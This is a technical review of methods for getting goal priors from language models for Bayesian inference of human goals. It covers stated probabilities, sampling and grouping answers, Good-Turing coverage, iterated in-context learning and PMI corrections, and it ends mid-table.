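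The full system gave the right hypothesis a posterior of 48.4%, against 1.2% when GPT-4o estimated the posterior directly. When the Japanese restaurant was open and Bob still turned back, the system's figure for that hypothesis correctly fell to 0.3%. But these results use a uniform prior, which gives each of the 20 hypotheses 5%. The results with GPT-4o's own priors appear only as a chart in the appendix, without numbers or discussion. The paper is therefore good evidence for the system's likelihoods but almost none for its stated priors.

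A second experiment supports leaving the arithmetic to a program. Gelpí and colleagues compared each system's posteriors with those of an ideal Bayesian observer. With GPT-4o, the correlation was 0.94 when a program applied Bayes' rule and 0.97 when the model did. With the weaker GPT-3.5, the correlation was 0.62 with the program and about zero without it. Asking a model for a prior requires less of it than asking for a posterior.

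The same gap appears in a recent robot system. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals*, Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues (2026) had a person and a robot arm build a structure from coloured pieces. Each saw only a flat picture of the intended structure from their own side. For each picture the person might have, the language model GPT-5.4 nano predicted what the person would do and compared this with the person's actual actions. It then wrote out a probability for each picture, which the robot used in planning and conversation.

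In a pilot with five participants, the teams needed an average of 5.2 steps with this goal inference and 6.4 without it. The average probability of the correct picture rose after each of the two updates. The starting prior was 0.25 for each of four pictures, which was reasonable because the experimenters assigned the pictures at random and a language model had no everyday knowledge to add. They never assigned one of the four, though, so the ideal prior was one third for each of the other three. The pilot shows that a robot can use a stated distribution over goals, but it does not test whether a model can state a good one before the person acts.

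A model may also give equal numbers without being told to. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a case where the only observed action was placing one block on another. The model gave every candidate goal the same score because there was too little evidence to choose between them. Equal scores would defeat the purpose of asking for a goal prior. Asking about 100 people may help, since this requires general knowledge about mornings instead of a judgement about one person.

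### Filling in Bayesian networks

The best large test of stated probabilities comes from Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows point to each variable from its causes or predictors. Each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. One entry might be the probability of lung cancer given that a person smokes. This probability has the same form as a goal prior, P(goal | situation).

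Nafar and colleagues took 80 published networks from fields such as medicine, engineering and business, and asked eight models to fill in their probability tables. They measured the KL divergence between each network's published probabilities and the model's, where lower is better. Every model without built-in reasoning beat the best simple baseline, an equal split among the possible values, whether asked for each probability separately or for the whole distribution at once. GPT-4o did best overall. When Nafar and colleagues swapped the variable names at random, so that the questions made no sense, the answers were only slightly better than random numbers, which shows that the models had been using the content of the questions.

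Token probabilities did worse than random numbers, but the comparison unfairly favored asking the model to state probabilities. Nafar and colleagues got token probabilities by asking for the most probable value and reading the probability of each possible answer. Like asking "how sure are you?", this measures confidence in the top answer. They also assigned zero probability to any value missing from the 20 most probable tokens, which happened in 12% of cases for GPT-4o and its smaller version.

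Such zeros greatly increase KL divergence. If the true probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 and the model gives 1 and 0, the divergence is infinite. Nafar and colleagues added 10⁻⁸ to each probability to keep it finite, which gives about 2.2 bits in this example. An equal split would give about 0.5 bits. The test is good evidence that stated probabilities contain real knowledge, but much weaker evidence that they are better than token probabilities obtained with a better question.

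There are other reasons to be cautious about applying the result to goals. Most variables in these networks had only two or three possible values, while a person in a kitchen may have dozens of goals. The networks were also public, so the models may have seen some of them in training. And Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best model on networks where one value was nearly certain but the worst where the probabilities were spread out, as they are more likely to be for goals.

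### Combining a stated prior with counts

Nafar and colleagues also combined the stated probabilities with data. Let qᵢ be the stated probability of value i and cᵢ the number of times it occurred. The combined estimate is

pᵢ = (α qᵢ + cᵢ) / (α + Σ cⱼ)

The terms αqᵢ are called pseudocounts because the stated prior has the same weight as α imaginary observations. Gusmão and colleagues add a constant k to every count, which is the special case where all the qᵢ are equal and α is k times the number of goals.

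Suppose a model gives coffee a probability of 0.6 and medication 0.4, and a new resident has made coffee on one morning and taken medication on three. The counts alone give coffee 0.25. With α = 10, the estimate for coffee is (6 + 1) / (10 + 4) = 0.50. With α = 1, it is (0.6 + 1) / (1 + 4) = 0.32. For a guest on the first morning, the counts are all zero, so the estimate equals the stated prior. As the mornings accumulate, the estimate moves toward the frequencies observed for that person.

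With GPT-4o's probabilities and three data samples, this method came closer to the published networks than the data alone did with 30 samples. Part of that gain comes from removing zeros, which any pseudocount does, but pseudocounts from the stated probabilities also did better at every sample size than pseudocounts from an equal split with the same α. With 10,000 samples, the data alone were best.

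Nafar and colleagues set α to one divided by the number of samples, so with three samples the stated prior counted as a third of one observation. At that weight, the prior matters mainly for combinations of circumstances that the data barely cover. Raising α to five times this value made the results worse. The experiment does not support giving a stated goal prior a large weight, but it also does not show that the weight should be this small in general.

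### Good directions, poor widths

Work on regression suggests that models are bad at judging how much weight their own estimates deserve. In Bayesian regression, the prior for each coefficient is usually a bell curve centred on the variable's expected effect, and its width expresses how uncertain that effect is. In *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics*, Riegler, Hellton and colleagues (2025) asked versions of Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT for such priors in two problems, predicting heart disease and concrete strength. Each model had to propose a moderately informative set of priors and a weaker, more cautious set, explain both, and state its confidence in each.

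The informative sets of priors had the right direction for every variable. For example, they gave men a higher risk of heart disease than women and had concrete getting weaker with more water. The widths were much less reliable. In the heart disease problem, many of the informative priors were so narrow that they conflicted with the data. ChatGPT's cautious priors were so wide that they contributed almost nothing, and both ChatGPT and Gemini centred their cautious priors on zero, which discarded the correct directions from their informative sets. All three models put more confidence (60 or 65%) in their informative set for heart disease, although for Claude and Gemini the cautious set was closer to the data.

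The stated priors did not significantly improve predictions in either problem. Riegler and colleagues point out that both datasets were large, so the data would outweigh almost any prior. In *AutoElicit*, Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2025) found substantial gains where labelled data were scarce. When they built a model to detect urinary tract infections in people with dementia, priors from a language model saved more than six months of labelling. Goal inference is closer to the scarce-data case, because the system often has only a single action to interpret.

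For a prior over a list of goals, the nearest equivalents to a regression prior's width are how far the probabilities are from an equal split and the weight α in the pseudocount formula. If the findings carry over, a model's ranking of goals is more trustworthy than the gaps between their probabilities, and the designer should set α from data instead of asking the model how sure it is.

### Round numbers and probability words

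One objection to stated probabilities is that they are too coarse. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) explains that people treat multiples of five as round numbers and often use them as approximations. So "65%" may only mean "somewhere in the sixties", and a model trained on human text probably uses round numbers the same way.

Rounding does little harm for common goals but can do serious harm for rare ones. If the right prior for coffee is 0.57 and the model writes 60%, the posterior after the person reaches for a glass is 0.30 instead of 0.27. But if 2 people in 1,000 come in to look for candles, an answer of 1 in 100 is five times too high, and an answer of 0 rules the goal out. String scores have a clear advantage for rare goals. The designer can reduce the problem by asking for counts out of 10,000 people, or by asking "one person in how many?" for unusual goals.

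Probability words are even coarser. A designer might ask whether each goal is "likely" or "unlikely" and convert the answers into numbers. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models ten times each for the number, from 0 to 100, that corresponds to each of 11 expressions, and compared the answers with averages from 20 studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did, and gave almost the same numbers for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". But they gave most of the others higher numbers than people did, especially "possible", at about 51 compared with 37 for people.

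In another test, Petridis and colleagues gave a model a number, asked for a matching word, and then asked separately what number that word represents. GPT-5.5 had the lowest average error, 4.5 points. Four of the smaller models had errors above 25, the error a model would get by answering 50 every time. One of the four was GPT-5.4 nano, which Mangalindan and colleagues used to track the person's goal in their robot system. When asked to explain its number for "impossible", GPT-5.4 nano sometimes mixed up the two ends of the scale, and in one trial it answered 90.

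Expressing probabilities in words therefore adds an error of several points even in the best model, and there is little reason to do it when the model can write a number directly. Asking for an explanation made most models' own answers more stable, but it increased the differences between models and did not remove the upward shift.

### Dependence on the phrasing

Stated probabilities may also change with the wording of the question. Nafar and colleagues found that removing the reasoning or adding more background had no effect on their overall results. This suggests that average quality is stable, but an average over 80 networks can stay the same while individual probabilities move in both directions, so a single goal prior could still change.

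In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared individual answers to two prompts that asked for the probability that a patient had a certain condition. The second prompt also said how the answer would be scored. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, answers to the two prompts differed about as much as answers from two runs of the same prompt. For Llama 4 Scout, a smaller model, the difference was much larger. So the objection seems weaker for strong models, at least when the prompt changes but the event doesn't. Rewording the goals is a harder test, because it can change what the model takes the event to be.

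### Does the model use the number it states?

A deeper doubt is that a stated probability might be unconnected to anything else the model does. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) asks whether stated confidence just reads out the token probabilities of the answer or reflects a richer evaluation. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites evidence that models compute their confidence while they write the answer, and that this confidence contains information the token probabilities lack. But the same paper calls stated confidence uninformative in the models its author had tested, even though the models' internal activity partly distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

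Yamin and colleagues looked for a mismatch between models' stated probabilities and their decisions. They asked for the probability of a condition in one conversation and for a diagnosis in another. If the stated probability captures all the model's information about a patient, also knowing the diagnosis should not help predict who is ill. For example, among patients given a 30% probability, those the model diagnoses as ill should be ill no more often than the others. In all 16 combinations of model and medical task, the diagnosis did help, though fairly little for the stronger models. Adding it reduced the prediction error by 5 to 6% on average for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, and by 15% for Llama 4 Scout.

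Smolin and Wilder reached a similar result with a broader test. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas (kidney disease, the party game Werewolf and social science experiments) and asked 16 questions about each case. Some questions called for a probability and others for a decision, such as whether to accept a bet. They estimated a single hidden degree of belief from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. For the best models, one stated probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance of the belief estimated from all the other answers. Weaker models did worse, and often required a higher probability to act when the same decision was presented as a bet.

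For the strongest models, then, a stated probability reflects something that guides their decisions. A goal prior does not strictly need this connection, because Bayes' rule only requires a number that matches how often people have the goal, and a model could act consistently on a wrong belief. The connection matters more when the same model also decides how to help, since a robot that states 0.6 for coffee and then acts as if coffee were certain makes its prior useless.

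## The case for sampling goals and counting them

String scores and stated probabilities usually start from a prewritten list of candidate goals, but sampling doesn't need one. A program asks a model the same open question many times, such as what a person went into the kitchen to do, and the share of answers that name a goal becomes that goal's prior probability. If some answers say the person went to feed the cat, that goal gets a probability even if the designer never thought of it. In *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue for this approach on practical grounds, because a robot in a home can't know every possible goal in advance and the likely goals change as the person acts.

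Sampling doesn't need log-probabilities, so it works on any model that returns text. It also works with models that reason before they answer. Each sampled answer follows a different piece of reasoning, so the share of answers naming each goal averages over that reasoning.

The main advantage over string scores is that different wordings of a goal add up. The chance that a sampled answer expresses goal g is

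P(answer means g) = Σ P(wording), summed over every wording that means g

The share of sampled answers that mean "make coffee" estimates the total probability of that goal without listing every wording and adding up the string scores, which nobody could do. This requires the program to identify which answers mean the same thing.

### Sampling and grouping

For the kitchen, the prompt could read: "A person walks into their kitchen at 7 a.m. on a weekday. What did they mainly go in to do? Answer in a few words." The program sends this prompt n times, each time in a new conversation and at a sampling temperature of 1, because a lower temperature would sharpen the result. It then groups the answers by meaning, counts each group and divides by n. With 100 invented answers, the result might be:

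| Answers | Goal | Sampling frequency |
|---|---|---|
| "make coffee" (31), "make some coffee" (17), "brew coffee" (10) | Make coffee | 0.58 |
| "take medication" (22), "take their medicine" (9) | Take medication | 0.31 |
| "feed the cat" (8) | Feed the cat | 0.08 |
| "find the car keys" (3) | Find the car keys | 0.03 |

The grouping step comes from research on semantic entropy, a measure of how much a model's answers to one question vary in meaning. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual rule, which puts two answers in the same meaning class if each implies the other. "Make coffee" and "brew coffee" imply each other, so they share a class. "Make coffee for her sister" implies "make coffee", but not the reverse, so it goes in a separate class.

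*Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) groups answers into classes using a small model trained to judge whether one text implies another. The model compares each new answer with one representative of each existing class. The answer joins a class if it and the representative imply each other, and starts a new class if it matches none. Each repeat of an answer adds to its class's count. With 100 answers and four classes, this takes at most 400 comparisons, whereas comparing every pair would take 4,950.

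The judge that groups the answers can make mistakes. If it misses one coffee answer in ten, coffee's prior falls from 0.58 to about 0.52, and the missed answers look like rare new goals. *Rarity Determines Minimax Rates of Semantic Entropy From Weak Pairwise Judgments* (2026) proves that with a weak judge, rare meanings determine how many answers are needed to estimate the entropy, and that far fewer are needed when few meanings can be rare. The number needed also changes if the judge recognizes some meanings better than others, according to *Meaning-Dependent Judge Sensitivity Changes the Minimax Rate of Semantic Entropy* (2026). Estimating the entropy of goals probably takes many answers, since people go into kitchens for many reasons that are individually rare.

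### How many samples are enough

If a goal has probability p in the model's answers, its sampling frequency has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p) / n)

For p = 0.6, the error is about 0.11 with 20 samples and 0.05 with 100. Halving the error takes four times as many samples. An error of 0.05 is usually tolerable for a common goal. In the kitchen example, changing the prior for coffee from 0.60 to 0.55 or 0.65 would change the posterior after the person reaches for a glass from 0.30 to 0.26 or 0.35, respectively.

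Rare goals are harder to estimate by sampling. A goal with a probability of 0.1 will be missing from a set of 20 samples about 12% of the time, since 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12. If a goal appears in none of the 20 samples, its probability could still be as high as about 0.14, because a goal that common would be missing about 5% of the time.

| Probability of the goal | Chance that 20 samples miss it | Samples for a 95% chance of seeing it | Samples for a standard error of one tenth of its probability |
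|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Almost zero | 4 | 67 |
| 0.1 | 12% | 29 | 900 |
| 0.01 | 82% | 299 | 9,900 |
| 0.001 | 98% | 2,995 | 99,900 |

For goals in the bottom rows, scoring the string or asking a question such as "one person in how many?" takes much less computation than sampling. Adding a small constant to every count, as Gusmão and colleagues did, prevents zeros only for goals already on the list, because a goal that no answer named has no count to add to.

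More samples only reduce the sampling error. They don't help if fine-tuning has made the model name coffee far too often, or if the model is bad at drawing at random even from probabilities it is given.

### Estimating what the samples missed

Small samples also make the prior look more certain than the model is. Work on semantic entropy typically draws ten answers per question. McCabe and colleagues tested five instruction-tuned models with up to 12 billion parameters and found that entropies computed from so few answers were too low on average, compared with estimates that used 100 answers and their string probabilities. They also calculated that ten answers should miss at least one meaning whenever there are more than four, if the frequencies of meanings follow Zipf's law (the second most common meaning is half as common as the first, the third a third as common, and so on).

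A program can estimate how much it has missed from the number of goals that came up exactly once, f₁. The Good-Turing estimate of coverage, which is the probability that the next answer will name a goal already seen, is

coverage = 1 − f₁ / n

Suppose 20 answers name coffee 11 times, medication 5 times, the cat twice, and the car keys and candles once each. Then f₁ = 2 and the estimated coverage is 0.90, so the next answer has an estimated 10% chance of naming something new. The statistician I. J. Good published the formula in 1953 and largely credited the idea to Alan Turing, who had developed it while working on the Enigma code. *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025) says that Turing had a simple justification for the formula, but Good later forgot the details.

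*Forking* (2026) gives a modern justification. A goal with probability p comes up exactly once in n answers with probability np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing by n gives p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, the chance that n − 1 answers miss the goal and the next one names it. Summing over all goals shows that the expected value of f₁/n equals the expected chance of a new goal after n − 1 answers.

The formula is right on average but can be far off in a small sample. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a bound on the error that holds with probability 1 − γ for any distribution:

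error ≤ 1/n + 2.42 √(ln(4/γ) / n)

At 95% certainty, the error bound for 20 answers is about 1.18, which is uninformative because a probability can't be wrong by more than 1. The bound falls to 0.52 with 100 answers and to 0.05 with about 10,000. Typical errors are smaller than this worst case, but a coverage estimate of 0.90 from 20 answers is still only a rough guide. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) points out that coverage also looks too low when the judge fails to group paraphrases together, because this inflates f₁.

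McCabe and colleagues used a modified coverage estimate to correct the entropy. Their test closest to an open question about goals used questions with up to 722 acceptable kinds of answer. On that test, the correction reduced the mean squared error from 0.39 to 0.27 for Gemma 2 and from 1.91 to 0.73 for Phi-3.5. The method corrects the overall amount of uncertainty, but it can't identify the missing goals.

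### Counting goals for a robot arm

Fu and colleagues use this kind of sampling in shared autonomy, where a person steers a robot arm with a joystick and the robot helps with the movement. Their system works out which goals are plausible, which of them the person has, and how to help.

A program turns camera images into a text description of the objects on the table. It sends this description, along with the goals the person has already completed or rejected, to a language model in many parallel calls. In each call, the model proposes a goal in the fixed format of an action followed by an object, such as Open(Oven). A language model then puts proposals with the same action and object into one bin, even if their wording differs slightly.

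The program goes through the proposals one at a time and stops when the Good-Turing coverage reaches 0.95. In practice, this drops goals that appear in only one call. Each remaining goal's starting weight is its count divided by the total count for the remaining goals. For example, suppose 40 proposals contain Open(Oven) 19 times, PickUp(Sponge) 12 times, Pour(Coffee) 7 times and two other goals once each. Coverage is 1 − 2/40 = 0.95, so the program stops, drops the two goals that appear once, and gives the others weights of 19/38, 12/38 and 7/38, or 0.50, 0.32 and 0.18.

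The stopping rule adapts to the scene. A table with many plausible uses produces more goals that are proposed only once, so the program reads further. But the rule can stop too early. With fewer than 20 proposals, coverage can reach 0.95 only if no goal has come up exactly once, which is already the case when the first two proposals are identical. If the model's distribution over three goals is 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the first two proposals agree 46% of the time (0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01). Taken literally, the rule would then stop and give that one goal a probability of one. Fu and colleagues mention no minimum number of proposals.

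As the person moves the joystick, the program compares the movement with the one the robot would make for each goal. It multiplies each goal's weight by a likelihood proportional to

exp(β × (similarity + 1))

where similarity is 1 for movements in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones, and β controls how fast the weights change. No weight can rise above 0.95, which keeps the system from becoming so sure of one goal that the others can't recover. The robot starts helping when a weight exceeds 0.8, and even then it contributes only a tenth of the motion. If the joystick movement points away from what the robot would do for every goal, the robot doesn't help at all. Meanwhile, the language model keeps proposing new sets of goals, so a goal missing from one set can still appear in a later one.

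In a study with 12 people, the system inferred goals more accurately than CASPER, an earlier system that commits to a single guess. People finished tasks about as often and as fast as with the joystick alone but spent less time steering, and 11 of the 12 preferred the new system. The study did not compare the prior with equal starting weights, so its effect is unknown. The prior may not have mattered much, since joystick evidence accumulates quickly. If β were 1, three updates that matched one goal and were perpendicular to another would multiply the odds between them by e³, or about 20.

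### Proposing goals and weighting them

Fu and colleagues use the same samples to propose goals and to weight them. Many other systems use a language model to propose hypotheses but get the weights another way. AutoToM, by Zhang and colleagues, does this and also removes unlikely hypotheses before the Bayesian calculation. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* has a language model generate a list of goals and then score how well each fits the person's actions and stated preferences.

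If a generator proposes goal g with probability Q(g), and the prior is P(g), then each sampled goal should get a weight of

P(g) × P(actions | g) / Q(g)

Dividing by Q(g) corrects for the generator proposing some goals too often and others too rarely. Suppose that in 100 samples it proposes coffee 80 times and medication 20 times, but the right prior is 0.6 for coffee and 0.4 for medication. Before any action is observed, each coffee sample has a weight of 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 and each medication sample has a weight of 0.4/0.2 = 2. The weights total 60 for coffee and 40 for medication, which matches the prior.

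If the samples come from the prior itself, P and Q cancel and each sample's weight is just the likelihood. *Large Language Bayes Is Not Reparameterisation-Invariant* (2026) describes a method that relies on this, where a language model writes statistical models that are then weighted using the data. A hypothesis that the language model tends to express in many different ways will get more samples. That is an objection to the language model's prior, and the weighting is still correct.

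*Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) kept the proposal and the prior separate. In its experiment, 100 people watched someone stack lettered blocks and guessed which English word the person was spelling. The blocks in each scene could spell about 150 to 800 words. The program used a simple model of letter sequences to propose words that completed the letters already stacked. It weighted each proposal by P/Q and by how well a planner could explain the moves, then merged identical proposals by adding their weights.

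The planner removed guesses that fitted the letters but not the behaviour. For example, "pink" was an obvious proposal when "i" sat on "n" and "k", but it became implausible if the person then put "t" on top of the unused "p", since someone spelling "pink" would have to move the "t" again. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared each method's distribution with people's guesses, using an overlap score from 0 to 1. The combined method scored 0.33 to 0.36, compared with 0.31 for exact Bayesian inference over all the words and 0.30 to 0.32 for the proposals alone. Two halves of the human group scored 0.44 against each other.

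Word frequencies in ordinary text made a poor prior in this experiment. They fit best when flattened with a temperature of 4, which made a word 10,000 times as common as another only 10 times as probable. Other priors taken from text may have the same problem. However, the fit was to observers' guesses, and people may guess more broadly in a word game than when they watch someone in a kitchen.

In *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023), Ellis faced the further problem that a model like GPT-4 doesn't reveal Q. In one of his tests, people saw a few numbers, such as 16, 8, 2 and 64, and judged which others followed the same rule. A language model was given the numbers and proposed rules. The program removed duplicates, then weighted each remaining rule by a separate prior and a likelihood. With 50 to 100 proposals, the results fit people's judgements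 decently when the prior was a string score, and very closely when Ellis fitted the prior to human data. *Wild Guesses and Mild Guesses in Active Concept Learning* (2026) uses a similar design with a prior based on token log-probabilities, which favours shorter hypotheses.

When Ellis generated rules without showing the model the numbers, the fit was poor, because there were too many possible rules to guess the right one blindly. The same can happen with goals. If a model is asked what a person in a kitchen at 7 a.m. is trying to do, few of its answers will mention looking for candles, but many will once the prompt says the person opened the candle drawer. So it makes sense to propose goals after showing the model the action, as long as the prior comes from a prompt that leaves the action out.

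### Counting the same thing twice

If the sampling prompt includes the action, the resulting shares are closer to a posterior than to a prior. Suppose a program tells the model that the person reached for a glass, then samples goals and gets medication 70% of the time and coffee 30%, which is the correct posterior. If the program treats these shares as a prior and multiplies them by the likelihood of the reach under each goal, 0.7 for medication and 0.2 for coffee, the normalized probability of medication rises to 0.89 because the reach has been counted twice.

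Another error squares the prior. Suppose 100 samples name coffee 60 times, medication 30 times and the cat 10 times. The program can keep all 100 samples with equal weights, or merge them into three goals weighted by their counts. Both give the right prior. But if it keeps the duplicates and also weights each one by its goal's count, the frequencies enter twice:

| Goal | Samples | Weight of each sample | Total | Resulting prior |
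|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make coffee | 60 | 0.6 | 36 | 0.78 |
| Take medication | 30 | 0.3 | 9 | 0.20 |
| Feed the cat | 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.02 |

This has the same effect as applying a temperature of 0.5 to the prior. The error is easy to miss because the goals stay in the right order and the probabilities still sum to one. The opposite error is to remove duplicates without keeping their counts, which gives the cat the same prior as coffee.

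A similar problem can arise when a program has access to string probabilities. McCabe and colleagues describe a version of semantic entropy that adds up the probabilities of the sampled answers in each meaning class and divides by the total for all the answers. To use this as a prior, the program should include each distinct wording only once. If it adds the probability of "make coffee" 31 times because the model wrote it 31 times, it again counts that probability twice, once through the number of samples and once through the value added for each sample.

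### Iterated in-context learning

Direct sampling shows what a model outputs when asked about a goal. In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) adapted a method that psychologists use with people. They tried to recover the prior that a model implicitly uses when it draws conclusions from evidence.

In one experiment, Zhu and Griffiths told GPT-4 a man's current age and asked how long he would live. If the answer was 65, a program picked a random age between 1 and 65, such as 51, and asked about a man of that age. If the next answer was 78, the program picked an age between 1 and 78, and so on. They ran 100 chains of 12 steps each at a temperature of 1 and took the final answers as samples from the model's prior over lifespans.

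The method, known as Gibbs sampling, alternates between drawing evidence from a hypothesis and drawing a hypothesis from the evidence. If the model draws its answers from the correct posterior, the distribution of goals in the chain converges to the prior, whatever the starting goal. In the kitchen example, the prior for coffee is 0.6, someone who reaches for a glass wants coffee with probability 0.30, and someone who doesn't reach wants it with probability 0.80. If the current goal is coffee, the next step produces a reach 20% of the time, so the next goal is coffee with probability 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.80 = 0.70. If the current goal is medication, the next goal is coffee with probability 0.7 × 0.30 + 0.3 × 0.80 = 0.45.

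| Step | Share at coffee if all chains start there | Share at coffee if all chains start at medication |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Zhu and Griffiths recovered GPT-4's priors for the strength of causes, the bias of coins and everyday quantities such as film lengths and baking times. For the everyday quantities, the most probable values matched those from earlier experiments with people. People tend to overestimate how long pharaohs reigned, and GPT-4's expectations were more realistic. In the published version, Zhu and Griffiths add that GPT-4's priors were often less variable than human ones, which would be a drawback in a goal prior. They also tested whether the recovered priors predicted GPT-4's separate judgements about causes. When one thing caused another, the correlation was 0.86, compared with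 0.85 for a uniform prior. When one thing prevented another, it was 0.79, compared with 0.72.

The coin result has since come into question. GPT-4's chains ended mostly near 0% or 100% heads, as people's do, which seemed to reveal a prior favoring heavily biased coins. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (Cui and Yu, 2025) showed that a model without such a prior could produce the same pattern. Suppose the model just repeats the proportion it is given, so that 3 heads in 10 flips leads it to predict 30 in 100. The program then simulates 10 flips of a coin with a 30% chance of heads, which might give 4 heads or 2. The number of heads drifts until it reaches 0 or 10, where it stays. Chains that start at 3 heads end at 10 heads 30% of the time, so the final distribution, unlike a real prior, depends on the starting point.

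Cui and Yu therefore started chains from different numbers of heads. GPT-4o mini behaved almost exactly like the model that repeats proportions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B gave the same distribution from every start, but it wasn't concentrated at the extremes. On lifespans, all the models they tested converged to similar distributions whatever the start. So the method can work, but the same model's results may depend on the start for one question and not for another.

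Convergence to the prior also depends on the model updating like a Bayesian. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) cites a proof that the convergence result carries over to language models if their learning from a prompt approximates Bayesian inference. But *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) found that this learning violates the martingale property, a basic requirement of Bayesian learning. Under this property, a model's predictions should not shift on average when it adds its own simulated data to the prompt. Newer results are more encouraging for reasoning models. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that models without reasoning moved far from the correct posterior after a few pieces of evidence. Reasoning greatly reduced the gap, and Gemma 4 31B mostly updated consistently for up to ten pieces of evidence.

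For goals, a chain would need a program that draws a plausible action for each goal, and any error in those draws would distort the recovered prior. Chains would also take more queries, since 100 chains of 12 steps use 1,200 queries to produce 100 samples. Zhu and Griffiths recommend their method for topics on which models avoid giving direct answers, but models readily answer questions about why someone might walk into a kitchen. Direct sampling is the better default for such questions. A designer who uses chains should start some from the goal of getting coffee and others from getting medication, to check that they converge to the same distribution.

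## When one goal can be worded in many ways

A string score measures the probability of one wording, but a goal prior needs the probability of the goal. If each wording expresses a single goal, the string score splits into two factors:

P(wording | situation) = P(goal | situation) × P(wording | goal, situation)

The first factor is the goal prior. The second is the wording's share, the fraction of the goal's probability that falls on this exact phrase.

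Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.6 to a person in the kitchen at 7 a.m. wanting coffee and 0.4 to them wanting medication. The wording "make coffee" gets only half of coffee's probability, or 0.3, because the model might also write "brew some coffee" or "get a cup of coffee". "Take medication" gets 90% of medication's probability, or 0.36, so comparing only these two wordings would make medication look like the more likely goal.

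| Goal | Goal prior | Share of the listed wording | String score | After normalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make coffee | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Take medication | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.55 |

The order has reversed. If the person then reaches for a glass, the posterior for coffee comes out as 0.19 instead of 0.30.

In surface-form competition, different wordings of the same goal split its probability, so a listed wording gets only a share of it. This distorts the distribution when shares differ between goals, because normalization cancels only a factor common to all of them. Goals that people describe in many ways are underestimated most. The length penalty on string scores is partly the same problem, because a long wording usually has a small share. A better language model doesn't remove the error, because even a model that predicted text perfectly would give "make coffee" only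 the share that matches how often writers word the goal that way.

### PMI and the whirlpool bath

Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named the problem and proposed a correction in *Surface Form Competition*. In one of their examples, the question is what a human who wants to submerge himself in water should use, and the options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. The right answer is the whirlpool bath, but a language model is more likely to write "bathtub", which isn't an option. The probability it gives to "bathtub" leaves less for "whirlpool bath", so "puddle" can score higher.

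The correction uses pointwise mutual information (PMI). It divides the string score by the probability of the same wording after a generic prompt:

PMI score = P(wording | situation) / P(wording | generic prompt)

For the common-sense questions, the generic prompt was "? the answer is:". "Whirlpool bath" is rare after either prompt, so its rarity cancels out.

Holtzman and colleagues tested the PMI correction on GPT-2 and GPT-3 models with 16 sets of questions. Depending on the model, it gave the best or joint best accuracy on 62 to 87% of the sets. With the largest GPT-3, it raised accuracy on one set of science questions from 33% to 58%. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing how a passage continues, the same model scored only 54% with PMI, compared with 77% with length-averaged log-probabilities.

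They also tried to remove the competition altogether, using a test of cause and effect called COPA. In the original version, a model reads "The bar closed because" and scores two endings, "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM". The flipped version scores one fixed ending, "the bar closed", after "It was crowded so" and after "It was 3 AM so". In the original version, changing "3 AM" to "3:30AM" lowered the log-probability from about −16 to about −20, making the ending roughly 50 times less probable. In the flipped version, the log-probability was about −12 with either wording.

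That example is better evidence than the overall scores. Holtzman and colleagues pointed out that every scoring method did equally well on the flipped test, but the methods have to agree there, because they differ only when they compare different strings. Comparing the accuracy of raw string scores before and after the flip is more informative. Accuracy rose in four of the eight models, fell in three and stayed the same in one. For the largest GPT-3, it fell from 85.2% to 83.6%, while PMI reached 89.2% on the original test. Competition clearly distorts individual scores, but the flipped test doesn't establish that it explains PMI's gains.

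### What PMI does to a prior

For a goal prior, PMI is the wrong correction even when it works as intended. If we split the string scores for both prompts into their two factors, the PMI score becomes

[P(goal | situation) / P(goal | generic prompt)] × [P(wording | goal, situation) / P(wording | goal, generic prompt)]

If people word the goal the same way in both contexts, the second bracket equals one, so the wording doesn't affect PMI. By Bayes' rule, the first bracket equals P(situation | goal) / P(situation), with the generic prompt as background. The denominator is the same for every goal, so PMI ranks goals by P(situation | goal). This is how likely the situation is given the goal, and it doesn't account for how common the goal is.

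Suppose the generic prompt describes someone in a kitchen at any hour, where the base rates are 0.4 for coffee and 0.1 for medication.

| Goal | String score at 7 a.m. | String score at any hour | PMI score | PMI score × base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make coffee | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Take medication | 0.36 | 0.09 | 4.0 | 0.4 |

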